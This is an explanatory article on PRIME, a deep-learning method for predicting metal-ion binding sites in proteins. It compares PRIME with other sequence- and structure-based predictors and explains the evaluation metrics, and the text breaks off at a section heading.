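# PRIME, a deep-learning method for finding metal-binding sites in proteins

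## What PRIME is, and what counts as a metal-binding site

PRIME (PRobe-based Identification of MEtal-binding sites) is a deep-learning method for predicting where metal ions bind in proteins. Shijie Xu and Akira Onoda developed it at Hokkaido University in Japan. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and three-dimensional structure and returns likely positions for each of 14 kinds of metal ion. One neural network scores each amino acid by how likely it is to touch a metal, and a second examines points in space near those with high scores. Xu and Onoda hope that biologists will use PRIME to search large databases for proteins whose metals nobody has noticed, and to help design enzymes and drugs. Their laboratory also runs a free web service, Onoda Lab's *PRIME*, which accepts a structure file, an entry code from the Protein Data Bank (the public archive of protein structures) or an accession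 number from UniProt (a catalogue of protein sequences).

A preprint on PRIME, *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*, appeared in October 2025. The journal version is in *Nature Communications*, but two Hokkaido University press releases give different dates for its online publication. *タンパク質の金属イオン結合部位を高精度･高速に予測する深層学習法を新規開発* (2026), the Japanese release of 18 August, gives 11 August 2026. *A better way to find where metals bind in a protein* (2026), the English release of 19 August, gives 12 June 2026. Both releases carry the same article identifier, so they refer to the same paper, and the university does not explain the discrepancy.

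### What holds a metal in place

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, folded into a particular shape. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. All residues have the same backbone but differ in their side chains, which come in 20 standard kinds. Side chains can't do all the chemistry a cell needs, and metals do some of the rest. Zinc helps enzymes break down molecules, iron helps carry oxygen in the blood, calcium relays signals, and potassium flows through the channels that keep the heart beating. Proteins that need a bound metal ion for their structure or function are called metalloproteins, and they make up roughly a third of all known proteins, according to Hokkaido University.

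Certain atoms of the protein hold a metal ion in place by sharing electrons with it. These donor atoms are nitrogen, oxygen or sulphur. In zinc sites, four residues supply most of them: histidine has a nitrogen in its ring-shaped side chain, cysteine has a sulphur, and aspartate and glutamate each end in a negatively charged group with two oxygens. Water molecules and the protein backbone can also supply donor oxygens. An ion's coordination is the number of donor atoms around it (the coordination number), their kind, and their arrangement (the geometry).

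For example, all three kinds of donor atom bind the zinc ion in MetE, an enzyme that makes the amino acid methionine. In the crystal structure described in *Cobalamin-Independent Methionine Synthase (MetE)*, the zinc binds the sulphurs of cysteines 620 and 704, a nitrogen of histidine 618 and an oxygen of glutamate 642 (the numbers are positions along the chain). The zinc is 2.30 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from sulphur, 2.07 Å from nitrogen and 2.14 Å from oxygen. The four donors sit at the corners of a tetrahedron around the zinc. In a perfect tetrahedron, the angle between any two bonds is 109.5°.

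Two facts about this site matter for prediction. Its first and last residues are 86 places apart in the chain and come together only when the protein folds. Also, mutation experiments had identified the histidine and the two cysteines, but biochemists thought the fourth donor was a water molecule until the crystal structure showed it was a glutamate.

Zinc usually has four donors arranged in a tetrahedron, but other arrangements also occur. In the representative sites surveyed in *Minimal Functional Sites Allow a Classification of Zinc Sites in Proteins*, about 76% of zinc ions had four donors, the rest had from three to seven, and 87% of the four-donor sites were tetrahedral. The combination of residues varies more. Four cysteines is the most common set in *ZincBind*, a database of zinc sites, but it accounts for only 1,129 of 7,489 distinct sites (15%). Bond lengths also depend on which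 residues bind the zinc. In *Validation and correction of Zn–CysxHisy complexes*, Touw, van Beusekom and colleagues (2016) recalculated more than 8,000 zinc sites built from cysteine and histidine, and found that the zinc–sulphur bond shortens as histidines replace cysteines. A program that looked for one rigid template would therefore miss many real sites.

Zinc, iron, copper and the other transition metals hold their donor atoms closer than sodium, potassium and calcium do. *CheckMyMetal* (Zheng, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) puts the distance to oxygen at 1.86 to 2.19 Å for the common transition metals, 2.4 to 2.5 Å for sodium and calcium, and more than 2.7 Å for potassium. Sodium, potassium and calcium usually sit among six oxygens arranged as an octahedron (one above, one below and four around the middle). Longer bonds give the oxygens more room to stray from that arrangement, so potassium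 sites can be quite distorted.

The donor atoms that bind calcium, sodium and potassium are also less distinctive than those that bind transition metals. Calcium normally binds at least two acidic side chains, which helps somewhat in identifying its sites. Sodium and potassium often bind backbone oxygens instead, which every residue has. A few backbone oxygens facing one another are therefore only weak evidence of a metal, whereas a cluster of cysteines and histidines strongly suggests a transition metal.

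A metal-binding site is ordinarily the place where the ion sits, together with the residues that hold it, but how far the site extends is a matter of convention. Andreini and Rosato (2022), in *Structural Bioinformatics and Deep Learning of Metalloproteins*, start from the donor atoms, add the residues or other molecules to which those atoms belong, and then include everything within 5.0 Å of these. Other researchers draw a sphere of fixed radius around the metal. MESPEUS, a database of metal sites, counts an atom as part of the site if it lies within the expected bonding distance plus 0.75 Å. Andreini and Rosato report that the different definitions tend to give comparable results in later analysis. The choice does affect which residues at the edge of a site count as binding.

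### How experiments find a metal

Most known metal-binding sites come from X-ray crystallography. As RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* explains, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at the crystals. They use the pattern of scattered rays to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into that map. Because the map is seldom enough by itself, they also use the protein's known sequence and the bond lengths and angles that proteins normally have.

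A metal ion appears in such a map as a peak, which is taller for ions with more electrons. The height is often not enough to identify the element, because sodium and magnesium ions have the same number of electrons as a water molecule, a potassium ion has as many as a chloride ion, and the transition metals from manganese to zinc have similar numbers. The best way to test for a given element is to collect data at X-ray energies just below and just above the point where it starts to absorb strongly. A peak that changes between the two belongs to that element. Without this measurement, crystallographers infer the metal from its surroundings.

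Even careful modellers can get that inference wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe an ion in a cell-wall protein of the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* that the modellers first took for magnesium because its bonds were short. Sodium fitted better, because all five donors were backbone oxygens, whereas magnesium, with its double charge, favours acidic side chains. In a more extreme case, crystallographers who relied on a single indicator of how sharply an atom shows up in the map placed 1,896 magnesium atoms in just four structures.

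Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not need crystals. Researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph thousands of them with an electron beam and combine the views into a three-dimensional map. The best maps now rival crystallography for detail, but they are less useful for identifying elements. *Blind prediction of complex water and ion ensembles around RNA in CASP16* describes the map as a "black-and-white" picture, with no ready way to tell an ion from water. *Cryo-EM resolves the structure of the archaeal dsDNA virus HFTV1* identifies the virus's zinc ions from the histidines around them and the geometry of the site. It identifies potassium from distances and geometry, supported by the presence of potassium in the solution. Prediction programs use much the same evidence, so a program that agrees with such a structure is partly agreeing with another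 prediction.

The results of this work go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which held 260,724 entries on 1 October 2026 (RCSB PDB, 2026). X-ray crystallography supplied 207,774 of these and electron microscopy 37,303. *Metal ions in biomedically relevant macromolecular structures* reports that about a third of the protein structures contain at least one metal ion, most often zinc or magnesium, followed by calcium and iron. Training data for a neural network is therefore plentiful for zinc but limited for many other metals.

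The archive also contains errors. *Elemental mapping in single-particle reconstructions by reconstructed electron energy-loss analysis* cites a check of 30 randomly chosen metalloprotein crystal structures, which found wrongly assigned metals in between a third and a half of them. Its authors think the rate is probably higher for cryo-EM. The sample is small, and a mislabelled metal may still be in the right position. But Onoda Lab measures PRIME's success on zinc against the ions that depositors recorded, so mistakes in the archive may make some correct predictions count as errors and some wrong ones count as successes. wwPDB's ongoing *Metalloprotein Remediation* project will not help much, because it covers the roughly 13,000 entries with larger metal-containing components, such as the haem group of haemoglobin, and leaves entries with only plain metal ions unchanged.

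### Structures without the metal

Far more proteins have a known sequence than an experimentally determined structure. AlphaFold2, a deep-learning program from Google DeepMind, narrows that gap by predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. It predicts the positions of the protein's own atoms but does not include metal ions. According to Hokkaido University, it also often fails to predict metal-binding sites, the parts of the protein that surround those ions, with high accuracy.

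The apo structure of a protein is its structure without the metal, and the holo structure is its structure with the metal bound. The two can differ because side chains may move to bind the ion. For example, four donors that form a tetrahedron in the holo structure may point in different directions in the apo structure. A search for unknown sites has to use structures without the metal, because a structure that includes the ion already shows where it binds.

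Earlier programs handled this problem in different ways. Andreini and Rosato write that CHED tests alternative positions for one side chain at a time, while BioMetAll ignores most of the side-chain atoms and relies on the backbone, which often moves little when the metal binds. When a user enters a UniProt number, PRIME's web service uses the AlphaFold model. Onoda Lab warns that this model is a single "apo-like" shape (similar to the protein without its metal), so PRIME can miss a site that forms only in the holo (metal-bound) structure.

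### Which residues, where, and which metal

People use "predicting metal-binding sites" for three different tasks, and a program can be good at one and poor at another.

One task is to identify which residues bind metal. The result is a list of positions in the sequence, which a program can produce without a structure. Shishir, Sarker and colleagues define a binding site as a residue location in the sequence in *A deep learning framework for protein-to-metal binding prediction using protein language models*. Such a list is useful to a biochemist deciding which residues to mutate, but it doesn't show how the residues group together. For example, eight cysteines might hold two zinc ions, with four cysteines around each, or some of them might belong to no site.

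Another approach is to predict the ion's position as a point in space. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the recorded ion. A limit of 5 Å is much looser than a limit of 1 Å, and for scale, a zinc–sulphur bond is only 2.3 Å long.

The remaining task is to identify the metal. The residues and position can be right and the element wrong, as with the sodium ion that was mistaken for magnesium. There may also be more than one right answer. Cobalt and nickel can often replace each other without stopping a protein from working, according to Zheng and colleagues, and the metal in a crystal may be the one that the experimenters used to purify the protein. PRIME is trained separately for each ion. Its first network predicts the residues and its second predicts the position, and the user chooses which of the 14 ions to look for. PRIME can therefore predict two different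 metals at the same position.

### Measuring whether a prediction is right

Researchers judge predictions of metal-binding sites by precision, the share of predicted sites that are real, and recall, the share of real sites that the program predicts. The share of correct answers is useless here because binding is rare. If four residues in a chain of 300 bind zinc, a program that labels every residue as non-binding is right 98.7% of the time but finds none of the four.

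Suppose that a set of test proteins contains five recorded zinc sites. A program proposes five positions, each with a score between 0 and 1. The positions with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 match recorded sites, and those with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 match nothing. Two of the recorded sites receive no proposal at all. The results then depend on the score at which the user starts to believe the program:

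| Lowest score accepted | Predicted sites | Real ones among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

F1 is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum. At a cut-off of 0.5, it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or 0.67. This average stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot get a high F1 by predicting so few sites that it misses most of them, or by predicting sites everywhere.

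A stricter cut-off tends to raise precision and lower recall, so a single row of the table can make a program look better or worse than it is. The area under the precision-recall curve takes in all the cut-offs. To calculate it, one goes down the list from the highest score, multiplies the precision at each real site by the gain in recall, and adds up the results. Each real site here adds one fifth to recall, and the precision at the three sites the program found is 1, 1 and 0.75, so the area is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.55. The two sites that the program never proposed add nothing. A perfect program would score 1.

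These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. If a program identifies three of the four zinc-binding residues in MetE and puts the zinc in the right place, its recall for that protein is 0.75 when the unit is the residue and 1 when the unit is the ion. A site also counts as "real" only if it is on record, so a correctly predicted zinc site lowers the program's precision if the crystal happened to contain no zinc.

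## What the amino acid sequence reveals about metal binding

PRIME's first network can work from the amino acid sequence alone because evolution leaves traces of metal binding there. Related proteins in different species descend from a common ancestor, and their sequences drift apart as mutations accumulate. But a mutation that removes a zinc-binding cysteine from an enzyme may stop the enzyme from working, so natural selection tends to eliminate the mutation. Binding residues therefore often stay the same while those around them change. Hokkaido University says evolution has preserved many metal-binding sites over millions of years, and Onoda says the sequences of today's proteins still contain this information.

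Biologists find these conserved residues with a multiple sequence alignment. They write the sequences of related proteins in rows, with corresponding residues in the same column, and look for columns that hardly vary. A conserved column is only weak evidence of metal binding, because evolution also conserves residues that bind other molecules, carry out reactions or keep the protein folded.

### Residues that change together

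Pairs of columns are more informative. Suppose most relatives of a protein have cysteines at positions 40 and 95, but a few have serine at 40 and alanine at 95. If the two positions nearly always change in the same species, the residues probably depend on each other. They might hold the same metal, so that once one is lost, selection no longer preserves the other. Biologists call this linked change co-evolution. It often occurs between residues that touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the chain.

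Early programs analyzed only residues close together in the sequence. In *Predicting zinc binding at the proteome level*, Passerini, Andreini and colleagues (2007) trained a classifier on pairs of nearby residues and found that accounting for the correlation between these residues significantly improved its zinc-binding predictions.

MetalNet extended the idea to pairs at any distance. *Co-evolution-based prediction of metal-binding sites in proteomes by machine learning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for cysteine, histidine, glutamate and aspartate, the four residues that most often bind metals. The program builds an alignment and scores how strongly each pair of these residues co-evolves. For each strongly co-evolving pair, a classifier uses the frequency of each amino acid combination in the alignment to predict whether the pair binds a metal. MetalNet then joins pairs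 that share a residue into a network. Most sites have several binding residues, so a cluster of linked pairs is better evidence than a single pair. Filtering for clusters raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.72, according to Peking University, where the team works.

Cheng's team ran MetalNet on all the proteins of four microbes and predicted 4,849 metalloproteins. About half had some support from related structures or other databases. The team confirmed several new sites in the laboratory, including one in citX, an *E. coli* enzyme that resembles no known metalloprotein in sequence or structure. Co-evolution can therefore reveal sites that a search for relatives of known metalloproteins would miss, although the team confirmed too few sites to estimate how many of the other predictions are right.

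Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *MetalNet2* that MetalNet also tended to mislabel cysteines in disulphide bonds as metal-binding. These bonds join two cysteines directly, and the bonded pairs mutate in much the same way as pairs that hold a metal. The new version replaces the frequency tables with numbers from a protein language model and separates the two kinds of pair better. It still needs an alignment, and its server usually takes several minutes per protein.

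Programs that rely on co-evolution can't assess a residue that has no co-evolving partner. The test set in *Co-Evolution-Based Metal-Binding Residue Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Rastegari, Tabakhi and colleagues, 2025) had 1,981 metal-binding residues of the four kinds, but only 1,826 had a strong enough link to enter the analysis. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 8%. That figure excludes binding residues of any other kind, which is a serious omission for sodium and potassium because they often bind backbone oxygens.

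### From hidden residues to a probability of binding

A protein language model captures much of the same evolutionary information without needing an alignment for each new protein. Developers first train it on a task whose answers are already in the data (self-supervised pre-training). LMetalSite and GPSite, two programs that predict metal-binding residues, use the language model ProtTrans. Yuan, Tian and Yang explain in *Genome-scale annotation of protein binding sites* that ProtTrans learned by predicting hidden amino acids.

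To train the network, the developers hide some of the residues in a sequence and give it the rest. For each hidden position, the network assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. If the hidden residue is a cysteine, for example, the penalty is 3.0 when the network gave cysteine a probability of 0.05 and 0.36 when it gave 0.70. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal weights (about 3 billion in ProtTrans) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of sequences.

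The network receives no information about metals, but training reinforces any regularity that helps it predict hidden residues, whatever the cause. For example, if the hidden residue is one of the two zinc-binding cysteines of MetE, the network can predict it better by assigning cysteine a higher probability when the other cysteine and the histidine are at their usual places in the sequence.

After this training, researchers run a complete sequence through the network and keep the numbers from one of its last layers instead of its guesses about hidden residues. The list of numbers for each residue is called its embedding. ProtTrans produces 1,024 numbers per residue, and a widely used version of another model, ESM-2, produces 1,280. The numbers depend on the rest of the sequence, so two cysteines in the same protein have different embeddings.

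Shenoy, Kalakoti and colleagues (2024), in *M-Ionic*, tested how much a residue's embedding captures about its neighbours. They trained their metal-binding classifier on one residue at a time, and again on residues in scrambled order, without changing the embeddings. Performance stayed the same, so each embedding already contained the information about neighbours that the classifier used. *ProtSAE* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a feature extracted from a language model's internal numbers, which was highly active at true ion-binding sites and mostly inactive elsewhere. But this was a case study, and the method steers features towards known biological concepts, so it doesn't prove that the language model had isolated metal binding by itself.

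The same embeddings can serve many purposes. For example, Onoda Lab's *pKALM* uses a protein language model to predict how readily side chains give up a proton. To predict metal binding instead, researchers train a classifier on proteins whose binding residues they know. The simplest version multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

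z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the residue's embedding, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the residue binds the metal. Training sets the weights and the constant.

The classifier can give two cysteines different probabilities because their embeddings differ. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, the weights were 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, and b were −3. A cysteine with the embedding (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) gets z = 3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 3.0 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. Another cysteine, with the embedding (0.5, 1.0, 1.0), gets z = 0.75 + 1.0 − 0.5 − 3.0 = −1.75, which gives a probability of 0.15.

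If the first cysteine binds zinc, its probability should have been 1, so the error is 0.27. Training adds to each weight a small fraction of this error multiplied by the matching number in the embedding. If that fraction is one tenth, the weights become 1.55, 1.01 and −0.53, b becomes −2.97, and the probability rises to 0.76. Real classifiers often have several more layers between the embedding and the final probability, but they learn by the same kind of correction.

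### Why rare binding residues make training hard

In the data that Yuan and colleagues used for GPSite, only 1.0% to 1.9% of residues bind a given metal. In the zinc training set, the figure is 1.63%. A classifier that ignored the embeddings and gave every residue a probability of 0.0163 would have an average penalty of 0.083, which is 88% lower than the 0.693 for one that always answered 0.5. It would achieve this without learning anything about zinc. The remaining improvement has to come from a small number of residues, and the other 98% can easily have more influence on the weights.

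A small false-positive rate also greatly reduces precision. If a classifier found 80% of the binding residues and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then in a sample of 10,000 residues it would flag 130 real zinc-binding residues and 98 false ones, a precision of 57%. For magnesium, whose training set has only 110 binding residues per 10,000, precision would fall to 47%.

The shortage is worse for some metals than others. GPSite had 1,646 training sequences for zinc but only 547 for manganese. One remedy is multi-task learning, where several metals share most of a network and each has its own final classifier, so the larger zinc dataset can improve predictions for manganese. Yuan and colleagues found that, compared with training a separate network for each target, multi-task learning raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.632 to 0.709 for manganese, but only from 0.843 to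 0.859 for zinc.

Xu and Onoda trained the network separately for each ion, which, according to Hokkaido University, lets PRIME capture the binding pattern specific to each metal. A drawback may be that training on calcium, for example, can't improve predictions for potassium. The university does not explain in its releases how Xu and Onoda dealt with the shortage of binding residues when they trained the sequence stage.

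### PRIME-seq and similar programs

PRIME's sequence stage, PRIME-seq, uses a protein language model to turn the amino acid sequence into embeddings, then gives each residue a probability of binding the chosen metal. Neither the releases nor the preprint's abstract names the language model or describes the classifier.

The choice of embedding model may matter. When Rastegari and colleagues changed only the embeddings in their program, F1 for binding residues was 0.783 with ESM-2, 0.754 with ProtTrans and 0.703 with a newer model, ESM C. But Shenoy and colleagues saw no improvement in M-Ionic when they replaced ESM-2 with ProtTrans.

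Four other programs use embeddings in broadly the same way:

| Program | Language model | Metals covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMetalSite | ProtTrans | Zinc, calcium, magnesium, manganese | Probability for each residue and metal |
| M-Ionic | ESM-2 | Zinc, calcium, magnesium, manganese, copper, cobalt and two forms of iron | Probability for each residue and ion |
| DMPmetal | Its own, with 1.2 billion weights | 29 metal categories | Probability for each category |
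| GPSite | ProtTrans, plus ESMFold for the structure | Zinc, calcium, magnesium, manganese | Probability for each residue and metal |
| PRIME-seq | Not named | 14 metal ions | Probability for each residue and metal |

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced LMetalSite in *Alignment-free metal ion-binding site prediction from protein sequence through pretrained language model*. LMetalSite passes the embeddings through a transformer, a network that can relate residues anywhere in the chain, and learns to predict binding sites for its four metals together. M-Ionic predicts binding sites for ten ions, of which eight are metals and the other two are phosphate and sulphate.

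DMPmetal has a simpler classifier but an unusual language model. Buchan, Moffat and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for the PSIPRED Protein Analysis Workbench*, say that the model was pre-trained on both sequences and AlphaFold structures, although users supply only a sequence. The classifier learned from binding sites that curators had recorded in UniProt.

GPSite also takes only a sequence as input, but it first predicts the protein's structure with ESMFold, a program that combines a language model with a protein-folding network. GPSite then connects residues less than 15 Å apart and passes information between them. It therefore uses spatial neighbours as well as the sequence, but its output is still a list of residues.

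### What the sequence leaves out

Even a correct list of MetE's four zinc-binding residues would not give the zinc's coordinates or show that all four bind the same ion. Co-evolution can suggest which residues belong to the same site, but it doesn't provide the distances and angles needed to tell whether a metal fits between them.

Many proteins consist of several chains, and sites where an ion binds donors from two of them are even harder to find. If the chains are identical, co-evolution may still link the residues, because both positions occur in the same sequence. Zhang and colleagues found that MetalNet2 could predict some of these sites. But the link looks the same whether the two residues meet within one chain or across two copies of it. These sites can be missed even when the structure is known. Onoda Lab warns that PRIME runs on one chain at a time, so it misses part of the metal's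 surroundings at sites between chains, which account for 4% of the ions in its zinc test set.

Sequence models can also rely too heavily on a residue's surroundings. Shenoy and colleagues replaced all the known binding residues in their test proteins with a single amino acid, trying each of the 20 in turn. M-Ionic stopped predicting binding at 72% of the zinc positions and 63% of the calcium positions, but at fewer than half of the positions for other ions. Some replacements, such as cysteine for histidine, might still bind a metal, so some of the remaining predictions may be correct. Even so, M-Ionic's predictions seem to depend partly on the kind of protein, and can persist after the binding residues have been replaced.

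Defenders of sequence methods can reply that language models learn some structure indirectly. They have good evidence: ESMFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from a single sequence by building on a language model's embeddings. Yuan and colleagues ran a useful test of how far this goes, by removing parts of GPSite and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Information available | Zinc | Calcium | Magnesium | Manganese |
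|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.793 | 0.468 | 0.288 | 0.607 |
| Predicted structure and the identity of each residue | 0.840 | 0.564 | 0.359 | 0.673 |
| Predicted structure and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.565 | 0.370 | 0.709 |

Embeddings alone do well for zinc, but adding a structure helps with all four metals. Since ESMFold calculated that structure from the sequence, the sequence must have contained information that the embedding-only version did not use. But ESMFold was also trained on known structures, so it added information that ProtTrans lacked. Once a structure is available, the embeddings add little for calcium (the table gives 0.565 with them and 0.564 without).

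Experimental structures helped GPSite further, raising its score for zinc to 0.890 and for calcium to 0.660. Some of that gain may arise because the metal had already pulled the side chains into place, which would not help in a search for unknown sites. *S1-Omni* (2026), a general scientific model that relies mainly on sequence, averaged 0.467 over nine metal ions on a scale where 1 is perfect, while LABind, a specialist program that uses structure, reached 0.655. This comparison also suggests that structure helps, but it is harder to interpret because the two programs differ in much more than their access to structure.

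Predicted structures contain errors that the sequence can sometimes reveal. AlphaFold2 does not model metals, and biologists have reported metalloproteins in which it wrongly joined cysteines by disulphide bonds. Zhang and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 had placed disulphide bonds between some of the cysteine pairs that MetalNet2 predicted to bind a metal. They suggest that such metal-binding predictions could help correct the structures, but for these pairs their only evidence was the two programs' conflicting predictions.

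## How PRIME places probes and judges their surroundings

Even with a perfect list of binding residues, PRIME still has to find where the ion sits, and almost every possible position is wrong. If a protein fits inside a cube 50 Å on each side and a program tests points 1 Å apart, there are 125,000 points, of which only about four lie within 1 Å of any given ion. A protein with one zinc ion therefore has roughly 30,000 wrong points for every right one. A finer grid does not improve this ratio, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of both right and wrong points by eight.

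### Earlier ways of searching

BioMetAll fills the protein with a grid of points 1 Å apart and applies the same geometric test to each. Its developers call the points probes, and Xu and Onoda use the same word for candidate ion positions in PRIME. By default, the test covers aspartate, glutamate, cysteine and histidine. For each of these residues, the program measures the distance from the probe to the alpha carbon (the backbone atom that carries the side chain) and to the beta carbon (the first carbon of the side chain). It also calculates the angle at the alpha carbon between the beta carbon and the probe. The source code of BioMetAll uses the cosine rule for this:

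cos θ = (a² + c² − b²) ÷ (2ac)

Here a and b are the distances from the probe to the alpha carbon and the beta carbon, and c is the distance between the two carbons. If a is 5.0 Å, b is 4.0 Å and c is 1.5 Å, the cosine is 0.75 and the angle is 41°, so the side chain points roughly towards the probe. When a, b and the angle all fall within ranges typical of known metal sites, the program counts the residue as able to bind a metal at that point.

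BioMetAll keeps a probe if at least three residues pass the test and no backbone atom is closer than 1 Å. It then groups the probes by the residues they share and ranks the groups by size. In the tutorial's example, an enzyme with PDB code 1DHY, the program returns 39 possible sites, the largest with 44 probes. Some sites overlap because a probe that four residues could reach also counts towards each set of three. Because the test relies on the backbone, it can still work on apo structures. However, a large group of probes only shows that there is plenty of space for a metal, not that the donor atoms are at the right distances.

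MIB2 compares the protein with known sites instead. According to National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which hosts the server, MIB2 covers 18 metal ions, and each template consists of the residues within 3.5 Å of a metal in a known structure. The comparison follows the approach Lu, Lin and colleagues (2012) described in *Prediction of Metal Ion–Binding Sites in Proteins Using the Fragment Transformation Method*. The program represents each residue by a triangle of backbone atoms. It calculates the rotation and shift that would place a triangle from the protein on top of one from the template, then searches for other pairs of triangles that the same movement brings together. The score for a group of matching pairs depends on how closely the atoms coincide and how similar the amino acids are.

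Template matching can work well between distant relatives. Lu and colleagues found that a copper template from the human protein ceruloplasmin matched the copper site of a bacterial plastocyanin almost perfectly. But the method can't find a site that resembles none of its templates, and adding more templates may help little. MIB2 has 2,446 zinc templates and its predecessor, MIB, had 499, yet Dürr, Levy and Rothlisberger (2023) found in *Metal3D* that MIB2's recall was only slightly higher.

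Metal3D uses a neural network instead of hand-written rules or templates. It divides a 16 Å-wide cube around each residue into about 33,000 voxels, which are small cubes 0.5 Å wide. The network estimates the probability that each voxel contains zinc. Metal3D then averages the estimates from overlapping cubes into one map of the protein and places an ion where the probability is high.

Dürr and colleagues compared the programs on a test set with 189 zinc ions, counting a prediction as correct if it fell within 5 Å of a recorded ion. Metal3D found 85 ions and predicted 9 false sites. BioMetAll found 75 but predicted 134 false sites, and MIB found 78 but predicted 180. Dürr and colleagues also developed Metal3D, but the difference in false sites is too large for a small bias to explain. Metal3D was better mainly at rejecting wrong sites, and PRIME also uses a neural network for that step.

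### Where PRIME puts its probes

PRIME tests only part of the protein. According to Hokkaido University, it places candidate points, or probes, around the residues that PRIME-seq scored highly, taking into account how those residues are arranged in the structure. Onoda Lab says the program then ranks the probes by coordination statistics, with an option to keep them all. Neither source gives the formula for placing a probe, the statistics behind the ranking or the usual number of probes per protein.

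Knowing which residues bind the metal greatly narrows the search because their distances from the metal limit where it can be. In MetE, the zinc is 2.30 Å from the sulphur of cysteine 620, so it must lie on a sphere of that radius around the sulphur. It must also lie on a sphere around the sulphur of cysteine 704, and therefore on the circle where the two spheres cross. The nitrogen of histidine 618, 2.07 Å from the zinc, reduces the circle to at most two points, and the oxygen of glutamate 642 normally rules out one of them. A program has to allow for errors in the structure and for side chains that have not yet moved into place, so it must test a small region instead of a single point, but that region is still tiny compared with a cube containing 125,000 points.

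The preprint, *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*, describes PRIME as novel, though BioMetAll used probes years earlier. MoM2, a zinc predictor that Laveglia, Ciofalo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Master of Metals2* five months after the PRIME preprint appeared, also selects residues first. Its neural network picks out likely binding residues from the positions of alpha and beta carbons, and MoM2 then applies BioMetAll's geometric test only to those residues. PRIME is more distinctive in the models it uses, since it chooses residues with a protein language model and then evaluates each probe with a network trained on structures.

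MoM2's results also provide some evidence that selecting residues first helps. On 412 apo structures of zinc-binding proteins, 56% of its predicted sites were correct, compared with 10% for BioMetAll. Selecting residues can't account for all of this difference, because MoM2 has ten more networks that check whether pairs of residues belong together.

### How much it helps to discard points early

A cleaner test comes from PrOMet, a program that predicts both the position and the type of metal. Park, Seok and Park (2026) built it in two stages, then tested it without the first.

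PrOMet starts with points on the protein's surface, at least 0.6 Å apart. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimates how likely each point is to be near a metal. The forest uses simple features, such as the number of donor atoms within several cutoff distances from 2.5 to 3.5 Å, and whether carbon atoms are in the way. PrOMet discards the points that score below a threshold, and a slower, more detailed neural network examines the rest.

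In the test set, the random forest kept only 2.76% of the points. Even so, 98.8% of the metal sites still had at least one point within 2 Å of the recorded ion. The number of false points for each true one fell from 1,224 to 37. (These figures imply that about 11% of the true points also disappeared, but a site survives as long as one of its points does.)

To see how much this helps, imagine a scorer that accepts every true point and wrongly accepts 1% of the false ones:

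| | False points per true point | False points accepted per true point | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,224 | 12.24 | 7.6% |
| After filtering | 37 | 0.37 | 73% |

Without the filter, the scorer's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.03% to achieve the same precision. This calculation overstates the filter's benefit, though, because the false points that pass the filter are the ones that most resemble real sites, and a scorer will probably accept more than 1% of them.

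Park and colleagues measured the actual effect by removing the random forest:

| Version of PrOMet | Precision | Recall | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.656 | 0.800 | 0.739 |
| Scorer alone | 0.078 | 0.814 | 0.386 |
| Scorer alone, retrained on unfiltered points | 0.435 | 0.134 | 0.205 |

The scorer alone still found most of the sites, but more than nine in ten of its predictions were wrong (a precision of 0.078). The closeness to the 7.6% calculated above is partly a coincidence, because PrOMet's precision counts whole sites after grouping neighbouring points.

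The scorer had trained only on points that passed the filter, so it had not learned to reject the others. Park and colleagues therefore retrained it on unfiltered points. Precision recovered to 0.435, but the scorer now missed 87% of the sites. Classifiers of binding residues have the same difficulty because nearly all their training examples are also negative.

A filter can also be too strict. When Park and colleagues replaced the random forest with a small neural network, the network kept only 0.06% of the points, and true points outnumbered false ones. But only 84.5% of the sites still had a nearby point, and the scorer cannot recover the others.

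PRIME has to make the same compromise, but it first selects residues from the sequence, whereas PrOMet discards points based on the atoms around them. PrOMet's results therefore support filtering in general, but they don't measure how many real sites PRIME-seq loses. If PRIME-seq gives a low score to every residue of a site, PRIME places no probes there and cannot find the ion.

Most sites have several binding residues, which gives PRIME-seq more than one chance to detect each site. If it had a 70% chance of detecting each of four residues, and the chances were independent, it would miss all four only 0.8% of the time. But they are unlikely to be independent, because all four scores could be lower in a protein unlike any in the training data. PRIME may also need more than one high-scoring residue to place a useful probe, but Hokkaido University does not say whether it does.

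### From atoms to a probability

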